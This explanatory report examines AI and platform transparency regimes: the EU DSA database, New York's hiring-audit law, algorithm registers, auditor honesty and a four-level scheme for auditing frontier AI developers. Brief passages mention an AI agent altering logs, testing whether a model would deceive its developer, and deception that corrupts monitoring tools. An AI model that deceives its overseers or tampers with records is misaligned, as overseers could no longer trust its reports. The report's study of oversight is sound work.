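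Platforms do not always file records quickly. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements that 16 large platforms and shops filed over ten days in November 2023. For content posted after the database opened, an average of 9.6 days passed between the platform's decision and the upload, which is still far faster than annual reporting. The DSA requires platforms to file "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days.

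Anyone can view charts on a public dashboard, search individual statements or download them. Programmers can also use a research API and a free software package. The European Commission's *Explore Data Overview* says the files for a single day can reach 5 gigabytes, so a journalist with a laptop could study a week of data but would struggle with a year.

Statements disappear from the search page after 180 days. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), the daily files remain available for 18 months, but according to the overview page, downloads cover five years. If the 18-month limit applies, researchers can no longer repeat a study of the database's first months unless someone saved the files.

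### What the records leave out

The database leaves out the moderated content and the user's options for appeal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that those options matter only to the user concerned. That is reasonable, but the format also has no field for the results of appeals, which would be very useful to monitors because a reversed decision is one of the few signs that a platform got something wrong.

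The database therefore records what platforms did but provides little information about how well their AI works. If a classifier removes a million posts in a week, the platform files a million statements, which would look the same whether 95 or 50 per cent of the removals were correct. The platform files no statements for harmful posts that the classifier misses. The sexualised images that Grok posted on X, for example, could enter the database only if X restricted them.

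A decision labelled "automated" may not involve AI, since platforms can also remove posts automatically using a simple list of banned words. The format also has no field for which software made the decision, or which version. If removals double overnight, researchers can't tell whether the platform updated its classifier or its users started behaving worse.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists ten questions that a record of a decision should answer. The database's format fully covers four and partly covers two. It does not cover why the case was open to dispute, what the outcome depends on, whether someone else could reach the same outcome from the record, or how to challenge it. Brandes also examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. The exact share is uncertain because the sample is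 small and a language model did the coding, though Brandes checked it.

### Comparing the database with platforms' own reports

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) covers all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the first 100 days. These made up about a quarter of the database, while Google Shopping alone filed two-thirds.

TikTok filed 1.36 statements per monthly logged-in user, roughly 180 times X's rate of 0.008. TikTok may have had stricter rules, more harmful content or better detection, or X may have left decisions out. The database doesn't include the number of posts on each platform, which would help narrow down the explanation.

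The DSA also requires platforms to publish periodic transparency reports with total figures. Trujillo and colleagues compared these reports with the database and found that the biggest discrepancies concerned automation.

| Platform | In the database | In its own report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 95% of removals automated | 45% of removals automated (adverts excluded) |
| Facebook | No decisions fully automated; 99% automatically detected and "partially automated" | 94% of removals automated |
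| Instagram | No decisions fully automated; 93% automatically detected and "partially automated" | 98% of removals automated |
| X | No automation at all | 37% of actions on content and 74% of actions on accounts automated |

The reports and the database cover somewhat different periods, so small differences between them mean little. Pinterest's report and its data in the database largely agreed. The different periods are unlikely to explain TikTok's discrepancy, because its use of automation would have had to more than double within weeks.

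The Facebook and Instagram figures may reflect a disagreement about what "partially automated" means. Meta, which owns both platforms, has people check the accuracy of its AI, which could be why it chose that label. Trujillo and colleagues argue that a decision is fully automated if no person looked at the item. Their definition is better, but the Commission's guidance had not made this clear.

No definition of the terms explains X's answers. X reported to the database that it used no automation, but its own report described models that sometimes act without human review. X also claimed to have acted on every item on the day it was posted, and classed 99.8 per cent of the items as synthetic media.

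Trujillo and colleagues also think X filed too few statements, because it filed 466,000 in 100 days while its own report listed 2.05 million actions in 54 days. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 1.89 million of those actions were against accounts for manipulation and spam, and the DSA does not require statements for deceptive, high-volume commercial content. Without those actions, X's report lists about 3,000 a day, fewer than the roughly 4,700 statements a day in the database.

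### Standard phrases and an invisible election

Many of the written explanations give the reader almost no information. Kaushal and colleagues found that Google Shopping used one standard text for the facts of the case in 99.5 per cent of its statements. In 98.5 per cent of its statements, TikTok used a single sentence saying that the decision followed an investigation TikTok had begun on its own initiative. AliExpress was more specific. For example, it told one seller that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product. Most of its explanations were in Chinese, which makes them less useful to European readers, but they show that a large marketplace can produce specific reasons in bulk.

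A year later, little had improved. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements that the same eight social media platforms filed from March to October 2024. The platforms had said in their annual risk reports that they took special measures for the European Parliament election in June. The researchers compared the number and speed of decisions before and after the vote, looked for sudden shifts, and examined the eight most prominent peaks.

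They found no clear response to the election except a burst of LinkedIn statements in September about election misinformation in comments posted several weeks earlier.

The platforms may still have acted. TikTok filed about 2.6 million statements a day, so 10,000 extra removals of election posts would have raised its daily total by only 0.4 per cent. The removals would still have stood out if TikTok had filed them under the category for harm to elections, which is how researchers recognised LinkedIn's. But if a platform filed such removals under a vague label, its records could look much like those of a platform that took no action.

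Tessa and colleagues also checked whether the quality of the records had changed. On average, platforms put 42.68 per cent of their statements in a vague category, "scope of platform service", in the first 100 days and 41.04 per cent in the last 100 days of the new period. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never filled in any of the optional fields the researchers examined. X still described 99 per cent of its decisions as manual and reported no delay between a post and its removal.

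Some errors were plain from the records alone. More than 12,000 TikTok statements gave a restriction date earlier than the date of the post. Under the Commission's guide, a restriction cannot end before it starts, but there is no rule that it cannot start before the post's date. One more automatic check would have caught these records, although TikTok could have found them too.

### Categories that overlap

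The Commission revised the categories in July 2025. It removed "pornography or sexualized content" and turned "scope of platform service" into "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". That catch-all is now the most common category in the database.

*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, October 2026) examined how well the new categories fit the rules that platforms write for their users. The AI model GPT-4.1 read 447 policy documents from 31 services and assigned each passage to one or more categories. The catch-all category received 21.4 per cent of the 6,225 assignments, often for passages also assigned to a specific category such as scams.

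That percentage is not reliable. One of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand and agreed with only 30 per cent of the model's labels, and with 12 per cent of its catch-all labels. The paper also confuses two fields when it says that more than 99.8 per cent of statements use the catch-all. Kaushal and colleagues found that 99.8 per cent gave the platform's terms, instead of the law, as the ground for the decision. The category is a separate field, so a statement that cites the platform's terms can still name "scams" as its category.

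The category list provides better evidence. The catch-all category's keywords include nudity, age restrictions and goods the platform doesn't allow, so it overlaps with the categories for protecting minors and for prohibited products. As Ranucci and colleagues point out, breaking any specific rule also breaks the platform's terms, so a platform can truthfully choose either category. The vaguer category may also be safer for a company worried about enforcement.

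The revision also makes comparisons over time harder. In 2023, Pinterest's most common category was pornography. "Adult sexual material" is now a keyword under the catch-all, so Pinterest's reporting could seem vaguer even if its moderation has not changed. The Commission publishes a table that matches old labels to new ones, but a removed category has no exact equivalent.

### Poor format or unwilling platforms

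If every platform has trouble filling in a field, the problem is probably the format. But when one platform fills in a field that similar platforms leave blank, those platforms could probably fill it in too.

| Problem | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms file suspended accounts under "other" content | Format | The list of content types has no entry for an account, even after the 2025 revision |
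| Meta calls decisions "partially automated" when no person saw the item | Mostly format | The guidance did not define the decision process clearly |
| Platforms overuse vague categories | Both | The categories overlap, but platforms also leave the clarifying keywords blank |
| Social media platforms do not give the language of a post | Platforms | Google Shopping gives it, and social media companies need it to sell targeted adverts |
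| Platforms reuse standard explanations | Platforms | The field allows 5,000 characters, and AliExpress manages to be specific |
| X reports no automation | Platform | Its own report contradicts this |

Platforms had only a few months to prepare before the database opened, which excuses some early mistakes but not repeating them a year later. Clearer definitions may not be enough. In a 2026 preprint cited by Ranucci and colleagues, Trujillo and others found that platforms still followed different procedures after the EU harmonised its reporting rules.

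Both research teams want the Commission to make more fields compulsory. This would probably work for keywords and languages, which a platform can choose from a list. It would help less with written explanations, because the field for the facts is already compulsory and platforms fill it with standard text.

### What a continuous feed for AI could carry

Hundreds of companies together file millions of records a day in the DSA database, all in one format, so AI companies would find it hard to argue that a shared feed is technically impossible. But each DSA record describes a clear event, when a platform restricts something. Most chatbot answers involve no such event, and nobody knows at the time whether an answer is harmful.

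Hourly totals are much more manageable than one record per conversation. A company with three products, each running four versions in 27 countries, would send 7,776 rows of totals a day (3 × 4 × 27 × 24). If companies filed a record for every conversation, one with a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day would send nearly five times as many records as the whole DSA database receives, and many would contain private information.

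| A feed could carry | Someone would have to find out separately |
|---|---|
| The date of each change to the model, instructions or tools | Whether the change made the answers worse |
| The number of conversations with each version | How many of them led to harm |
| The number of requests that a filter blocked | How many dangerous requests it missed |
| The number of complaints | How many of the complaints were justified |

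The version number would be the most valuable field, and the DSA format has no equivalent. The scribe's March error rate would be labelled with the version it was measured on. When the maker changed the model in April, a hospital would see that the figure no longer applied, even before anyone had measured the new rate. Clinicians could add that rate to the same record weeks later, once they had checked enough notes.

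A feed would miss models that people run on their own machines, and it would depend on companies to report accurately. X has filed implausible answers in the correct format since 2023, so an AI feed would need a second source to check it against. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such checks for the DSA database. One would compare its totals with the platforms' published reports, and the other would compare individual statements with internal data that regulators and approved researchers can request. AI developers have no general duty to open their internal data to researchers, so a new law or contract would have to provide that access before the second check could be used on an AI feed.

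## Hiring tools and government algorithms: what happened when publication was required

Employers and government departments mostly use AI that someone else built, but some must publish information about it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to post yearly bias audits of their hiring software. Several governments have also told their departments to list the algorithms they use. The resulting records have large gaps, and outsiders cannot tell how large the gaps are in New York.

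### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", programs that use AI, machine learning or statistics to score or sort people and that "substantially" assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other factors.

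The law covers employers and employment agencies filling jobs at an office in the city, even part-time, or remote jobs attached to such an office. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), screening applicants counts as a decision, but searching a bank of CVs for people who have not applied does not. The software vendor has no duties under the law but may arrange an audit for its customers.

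An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary on its website that includes:

- the date of the audit and the source of the data
- the number of applicants and the selection rate in each group, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined
- each group's impact ratio, which compares its selection rate with the highest group's
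- the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown
- the date the employer began using the tool

The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. This law doesn't stop an employer from using a tool with a very poor result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

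### Working out the impact ratio

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 30 per cent and 20 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is:

0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The software would have had to pass 48 women to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

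Combining sex and race can reveal a problem that the separate figures hide. In this invented example, each group has 100 applicants:

| Group | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 24 | 0.80 |
| White women | 30 | 1.00 |
| Black men | 30 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 20 | 0.67 |

The rates are 27 per cent for all men and 25 per cent for all women, a ratio of 0.93. The ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants is also 0.93. Only the figures that combine sex and race show that Black women do badly, so the city was right to require them. However, the city does not require a margin of error. With 100 people in each group, a tool that treated two groups identically would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more about one time in ten.

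For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can be very misleading if the employer interviews only the few highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of women's share to men's is 1. But the ten highest scorers could be nine men and one woman, and if only those ten were interviewed, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's would be 0.11.

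### A search of 391 employers' websites

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, which the researchers had drawn mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report the results:

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
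|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The figures do not show that 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. An employer may have posted nothing because it did not use such a tool, or because it had decided that its tool fell outside the definition. It may not have known about the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have withheld a bad result. Some employers may have posted an audit that the students did not find, or sent notices only to applicants, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply.

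Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that publish, but they do not know how many should. The 14 audits would mean 7 per cent compliance if 200 of the 267 employers with New York jobs used tools covered by the law, but 70 per cent if only 20 did.

The definition makes this very hard to resolve because it depends on how much weight the employer gives the software. Two companies can buy the same program and have different duties. A company that ranks applicants by their scores must publish an audit, but one that treats the score as one of several equal factors need not. Neither company's website would show how it uses the scores.

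The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs in order to comply. Another employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

### Who publishes, and what the audits leave out

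An employer that publishes an unfavourable audit gives potential evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. The largest fine for one violation lasting a whole year would be $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost much more. A lawyer might reasonably advise an employer that it is safer not to publish.

The published results fit this explanation. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search, although it may simply have stopped using the tool.

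In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. The earlier result was a share of ratios and this one is a share of audits, so both can be true. If 3 per cent of ratios were low and each audit contained 20 independent ratios, about 46 per cent of audits would include at least one low ratio.

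Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* more applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between:

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

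Suppose the tool selects 30 per cent of men and 54 of 200 women, which gives the women a comfortable ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 54 out of 250 and their ratio would fall to 0.72. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the ratio would rise to 1.39.

On this calculation, 70 per cent of the ratios could actually be below 0.8. This is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are very unlikely to all come from one group. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the known applicants, 28 per cent could still be below 0.8. An applicant can therefore learn much less from a ratio given without a range than it might seem.

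Some audits barely described the tool. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, which the law allows when an employer has too little data from real applicants. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores could not show how the real software treats people.

Employers may also pool their data with data from other companies that use the same tool. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some results, and readers could not tell how much of the data came from each company. One company might set a much higher passing score than the others, which would affect its applicants quite differently.

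Finding and comparing the audits took the researchers hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central collection and sets no file format. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The law requires the date the employer began using the tool, but 86 per cent of the audits omitted it. The researchers also found no version numbers that would show whether a tool had changed between audits. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

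### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

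In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consulting firm that carries out these audits and produced the reports with shared results that Gerchick and colleagues found.

The 17 were potential violations, and the city has not agreed to investigate them all. Still, borderline cases alone probably don't explain such a large difference. The Comptroller found that the department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

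The choice of companies was a bigger weakness than the quality of the review. The department took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, whose researchers had looked for employers with published audits. This was a good use of outsiders' work, but it meant the department checked only companies that had already posted something and missed any that ignored the law completely.

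Otherwise the department waited for complaints, and few came. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. A better hotline would help only a little, because an applicant who receives no notice usually does not know that software scored them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is true but means little when nobody can tell why an employer has published nothing. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

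Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller later concluded that the department had this power. The department cited a shortage of resources, which suggests that the Comptroller was right.

That explanation is weaker now. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

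### Governments that list their own algorithms

New York City has had similar trouble with its own agencies. In March 2026, the city listed a record number of tools in its annual report on agency algorithms. A few months later, state auditors found that it still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026).

Britain's register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains that each record has a plain-language summary for the public and a detailed part for experts. The standard became compulsory for central government in February 2024, but nine months later the register held only nine records. The Guardian pointed out that none of them covered the AI used in the welfare system, by the Home Office or by the police, although public bodies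 had awarded dozens of contracts for such services.

Contracts and freedom of information requests are among the best ways to find what a register omits. In December 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used such a request to obtain an internal assessment of software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. The assessment showed that the software treated people differently by age, disability and nationality.

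The government then promised that, by the end of 2025, it would publish records for all the tools it had identified in its departments by March 2025. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that the government kept this promise and that the register had 125 records by April 2026. Setting a deadline seems to have got departments to publish records when the general duty had not. But the promise did not cover tools identified after March 2025 or the public bodies attached to departments.

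The Netherlands opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Registration was not legally required. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they used and counted 433 systems. Only 5 per cent, or about 22, were in the register. Because the Court of Audit could question the organisations directly, it could work out how many systems the register should have contained, a figure New York's researchers never had.

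US federal agencies have had to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses under an executive order from December 2020. The combined inventory listed more than 1,700 uses in December 2024, but it leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A year earlier, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it checked. Some agencies had listed programs that they later decided were not AI.

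Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find or contained little information.

The number of entries in a register is also a poor measure of how much AI a government uses. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, imagines two airports that buy face recognition from the same vendor. Both versions use the same models, but one is faster and has a different interface. The EU's AI Act has no clear test for whether these are one system or two. A register that counted them separately would look more thorough but give the public no more information.

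### What the EU changed about registration

The AI Act creates an EU-wide public database of high-risk systems. Providers must register the systems they sell for uses such as hiring, and public bodies must register the ones they use. Private employers do not have to register their use, so a job applicant could look up a CV-sorting tool but not the companies that use it. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section the public cannot see.

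The duty to register depends on whether a system counts as high-risk. The amendments of July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules, so the database will probably contain little before December 2027.

A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk despite being meant for a listed use, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The original Act required the provider to register that decision too. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, reports that the Parliament and the Council both put it back. The final text of the amendments keeps it, with a simpler form.

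Local Law 144 has no such requirement, so a New York employer that thinks its tool is exempt leaves no public record of that decision. In the EU, the provider will have to state publicly that it considers its system exempt, and a researcher or rival can dispute the claim. Some missing registrations will still be ambiguous, because a provider that thinks its product is unrelated to any listed use will not register at all.

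### Failures of duty, format and enforcement

More inspectors would not have solved all of these problems, and neither would a better form.

| Failure | Main cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can interpret an employer's silence | Duty: employers decide privately whether the law covers them | A short public declaration from every large employer |
| Employers withhold bad audits | Duty and enforcement: publishing creates legal risk, while silence rarely brings a fine | Filing every audit with the city, and fines for withholding one |
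| Impact ratios hide missing data | Format: the summary gives the number of unknown applicants but no range for the ratio | A required range beside each ratio |
| Old audits disappear | Format: each employer posts its own, and nobody has to keep them | A central archive with version numbers |
| The city found one problem where state auditors found 17 | Enforcement: staff did not use the procedures they had | Structured reviews, with technical help |
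| Britain's register had nine records after nine months | Enforcement: departments faced no firm deadline | The dated promise that the government later made |
| The Dutch register missed most AI systems | Duty: registration was voluntary | A legal duty, checked against a survey like the Court of Audit's |

The declaration would be the cheapest of these remedies. Each year, an employer could state that it uses no automated hiring tools, that it uses one covered by the law, or that it uses one it considers exempt and why. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, so a declaration may be the only sign that software was involved. US road safety officials can do without such declarations because crashes usually leave witnesses and damaged cars. A declaration would also give the city a specific claim to check, because an employer that falsely denied using a tool could no longer say it had merely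 read the definition differently.

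## Checking that reports are true

A company can put a false statement into a correctly formatted report. Outsiders could challenge X's claim to use no automation by comparing it with X's own transparency report, and Cruise's incomplete crash reports by comparing them with the car's video. For many AI systems, outsiders can't easily find a second record like these, so someone has to search for one.

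### What each kind of check can miss

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an independent measurement | A published error rate far below the rate that outsiders find | Small differences, and anything outsiders cannot measure, such as a model that only employees use |
| Inspection of records | A complaint in the company's files that should have been in its report | Events nobody recorded, and logs that a person or an AI agent has altered |
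| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment, such as an order to delete a test result | Faults that no employee noticed, or that only a few easily identified people know about |
| Formal audit | Gaps between a company's stated policy and its practice | Anything outside the agreed scope, and skilled deception |

Suppose the maker of an AI scribe reports 3 serious errors per 1,000 notes. Clinicians at one hospital check 2,000 notes and find 14 errors, when they would expect 6 at the reported rate. Chance alone would produce a result that bad less than once in 200 tries. The hospital may have noisier rooms than the maker's test sites, so the result does not yet prove that the maker lied, but it is a good reason to inspect the maker's records.

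An inspector who looks up each reported incident in the company's files can find invented or altered entries, but not incidents the company left out. To find omissions, the inspector has to start from raw material such as complaints and check whether the serious ones reached the report. If the company left out one serious complaint in 100, the inspector would need to trace about 300 serious complaints to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an omission. The inspector also has to choose the sample, because a company that chose it could avoid the awkward files.

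Brundage and colleagues suggest another check on AI developers, which they call compute accounting. An auditor adds up the computing power used by every project the developer has disclosed and compares the sum with the developer's total use. A large gap could mean that the developer is hiding a model, or just that it keeps poor records. The method is technically difficult, and in a short audit the auditor would probably have to accept the developer's figures without verifying them.

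Employees can reveal information that isn't in any file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, protects "covered employees" who disclose violations. It defines them as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who noticed a false usage figure would probably have to rely on other laws for protection. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, but its reports go to the company, not the public.

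A company can also refuse to hand over records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat a refusal without a good reason as evidence against the company, as financial auditors already do. Otherwise, refusing would be the easiest way to hide something.

### When silence pays

A company that cares only about money will stay silent about an incident when:

cost of disclosure > chance of detection × penalty

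New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent (an assumption, since nobody knows the true figure), the expected fine is at most $100,000. The Act's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which take in $100,000 in less than two hours. If disclosure would lose such a company even one medium-sized customer, it would save money by staying silent.

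Reputational and legal costs change the calculation, but they arise on both sides. A company that discloses an incident may face lawsuits and lose customers. If it hides the incident and somebody finds out, it faces the same losses, plus the fine and the extra damage from the cover-up. Disclosure is therefore cheaper only if:

D < p × (D + F + C)

Here D is the cost of disclosure, p the chance of detection, F the fine and C the cost of the cover-up. The table uses an assumed disclosure cost of $5 million.

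| Extra cost if somebody finds out | Total cost if caught | Expected cost of silence at 10% | Disclosure is cheaper if the chance of detection exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $6 million | $0.6 million | 83% |
| The fine and $20 million in further lawsuits and lost customers | $26 million | $2.6 million | 19% |
| All of these and a suspension that costs $180 million | $206 million | $20.6 million | 2.4% |

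In the first two cases, staying silent costs less than disclosing. In the second, disclosure would become cheaper if the chance of detection rose to 20 per cent, or if the chance stayed at 10 per cent and the fine exceeded $25 million. Better detection therefore looks more promising than a modest increase in fines. Cruise's experience is closest to the last row, because it lost its permits.

Lawmakers can also reduce the harm that disclosure does to a company, which is probably the best argument for California's decision to keep incident reports out of public records. Companies are less calculating than the formula implies. An executive may be honest, or may fear personal disgrace more than any loss to the company. But an executive may also hide a problem that the company would do better to disclose, to avoid being blamed for it.

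### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Hiring an auditor helps little if the auditor also gains from a false report. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that reputation keeps auditors honest, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But an auditor can also win business through a reputation for leniency, and this seems to have happened in the Indian state of Gujarat.

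Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. No audit firm could serve a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

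Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different system, which they ran with the regulator. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them in the new scheme, which worked like this:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
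2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors.

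| Readings | Old system | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the particle limit, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent did. The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the scheme.

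Pollution also fell, and about six months after the last audits, average emissions at factories in the new scheme were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, which is borderline statistically significant, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator punished them hardest. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

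The trial can't show which part of the scheme had the most effect, because every factory in the scheme got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, so that pay probably had an effect of its own. The scheme did not increase the share of factories that filed an audit. Roughly three in ten filed none in both groups.

### How far the result carries over to AI

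AI developers also usually choose and pay their assessors, which creates much the same conflict of interest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sensibly recommends rotating evaluators so that they do not grow too close to a company. But the trial suggests that this and other usual remedies may not be enough, because Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though the state already had rotation, qualification rules and the threat of losing a licence.

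Repeat checks would be harder to apply to AI. A second engineer can measure smoke from the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and expect a similar result. But two competent teams testing whether a model would deceive its developer may choose different tests and reach different answers. Their disagreement would not show that either team had cheated, and there would be no agreed answer on which to base an accuracy bonus.

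Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while only a few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models. Developers may also fear that an assigned auditor who works for a rival will leak their secrets.

The method should transfer much better to simple measurements that auditors repeat often. A second team could check an AI scribe's notes against the same recordings, or recalculate the figures in New York City's bias audits from the original data. If the team rechecked a random fifth of an auditor's reports, an auditor who had falsified ten would have about an 11 per cent chance that none of the ten would be rechecked (0.8^10). This use is close to what Duflo and colleagues tested, though they caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

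Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes something like Gujarat's central fund. The leading AI companies would pool money, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first part. That would weaken the financial tie between a developer and its assessor. But Duflo and colleagues point out that central payment without random assignment still lets companies look for a lenient auditor. An industry-run fund might also favour assessors the whole industry is comfortable with.

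### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. The table shows the plan's four levels of assurance, and the costs in it are rough guesses.

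| Level | Time and cost | Access | Can catch | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Extensive internal documents, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Negligence; selective use of favourable test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
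| 3: high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; any relevant employee; internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools themselves |
| 4: very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

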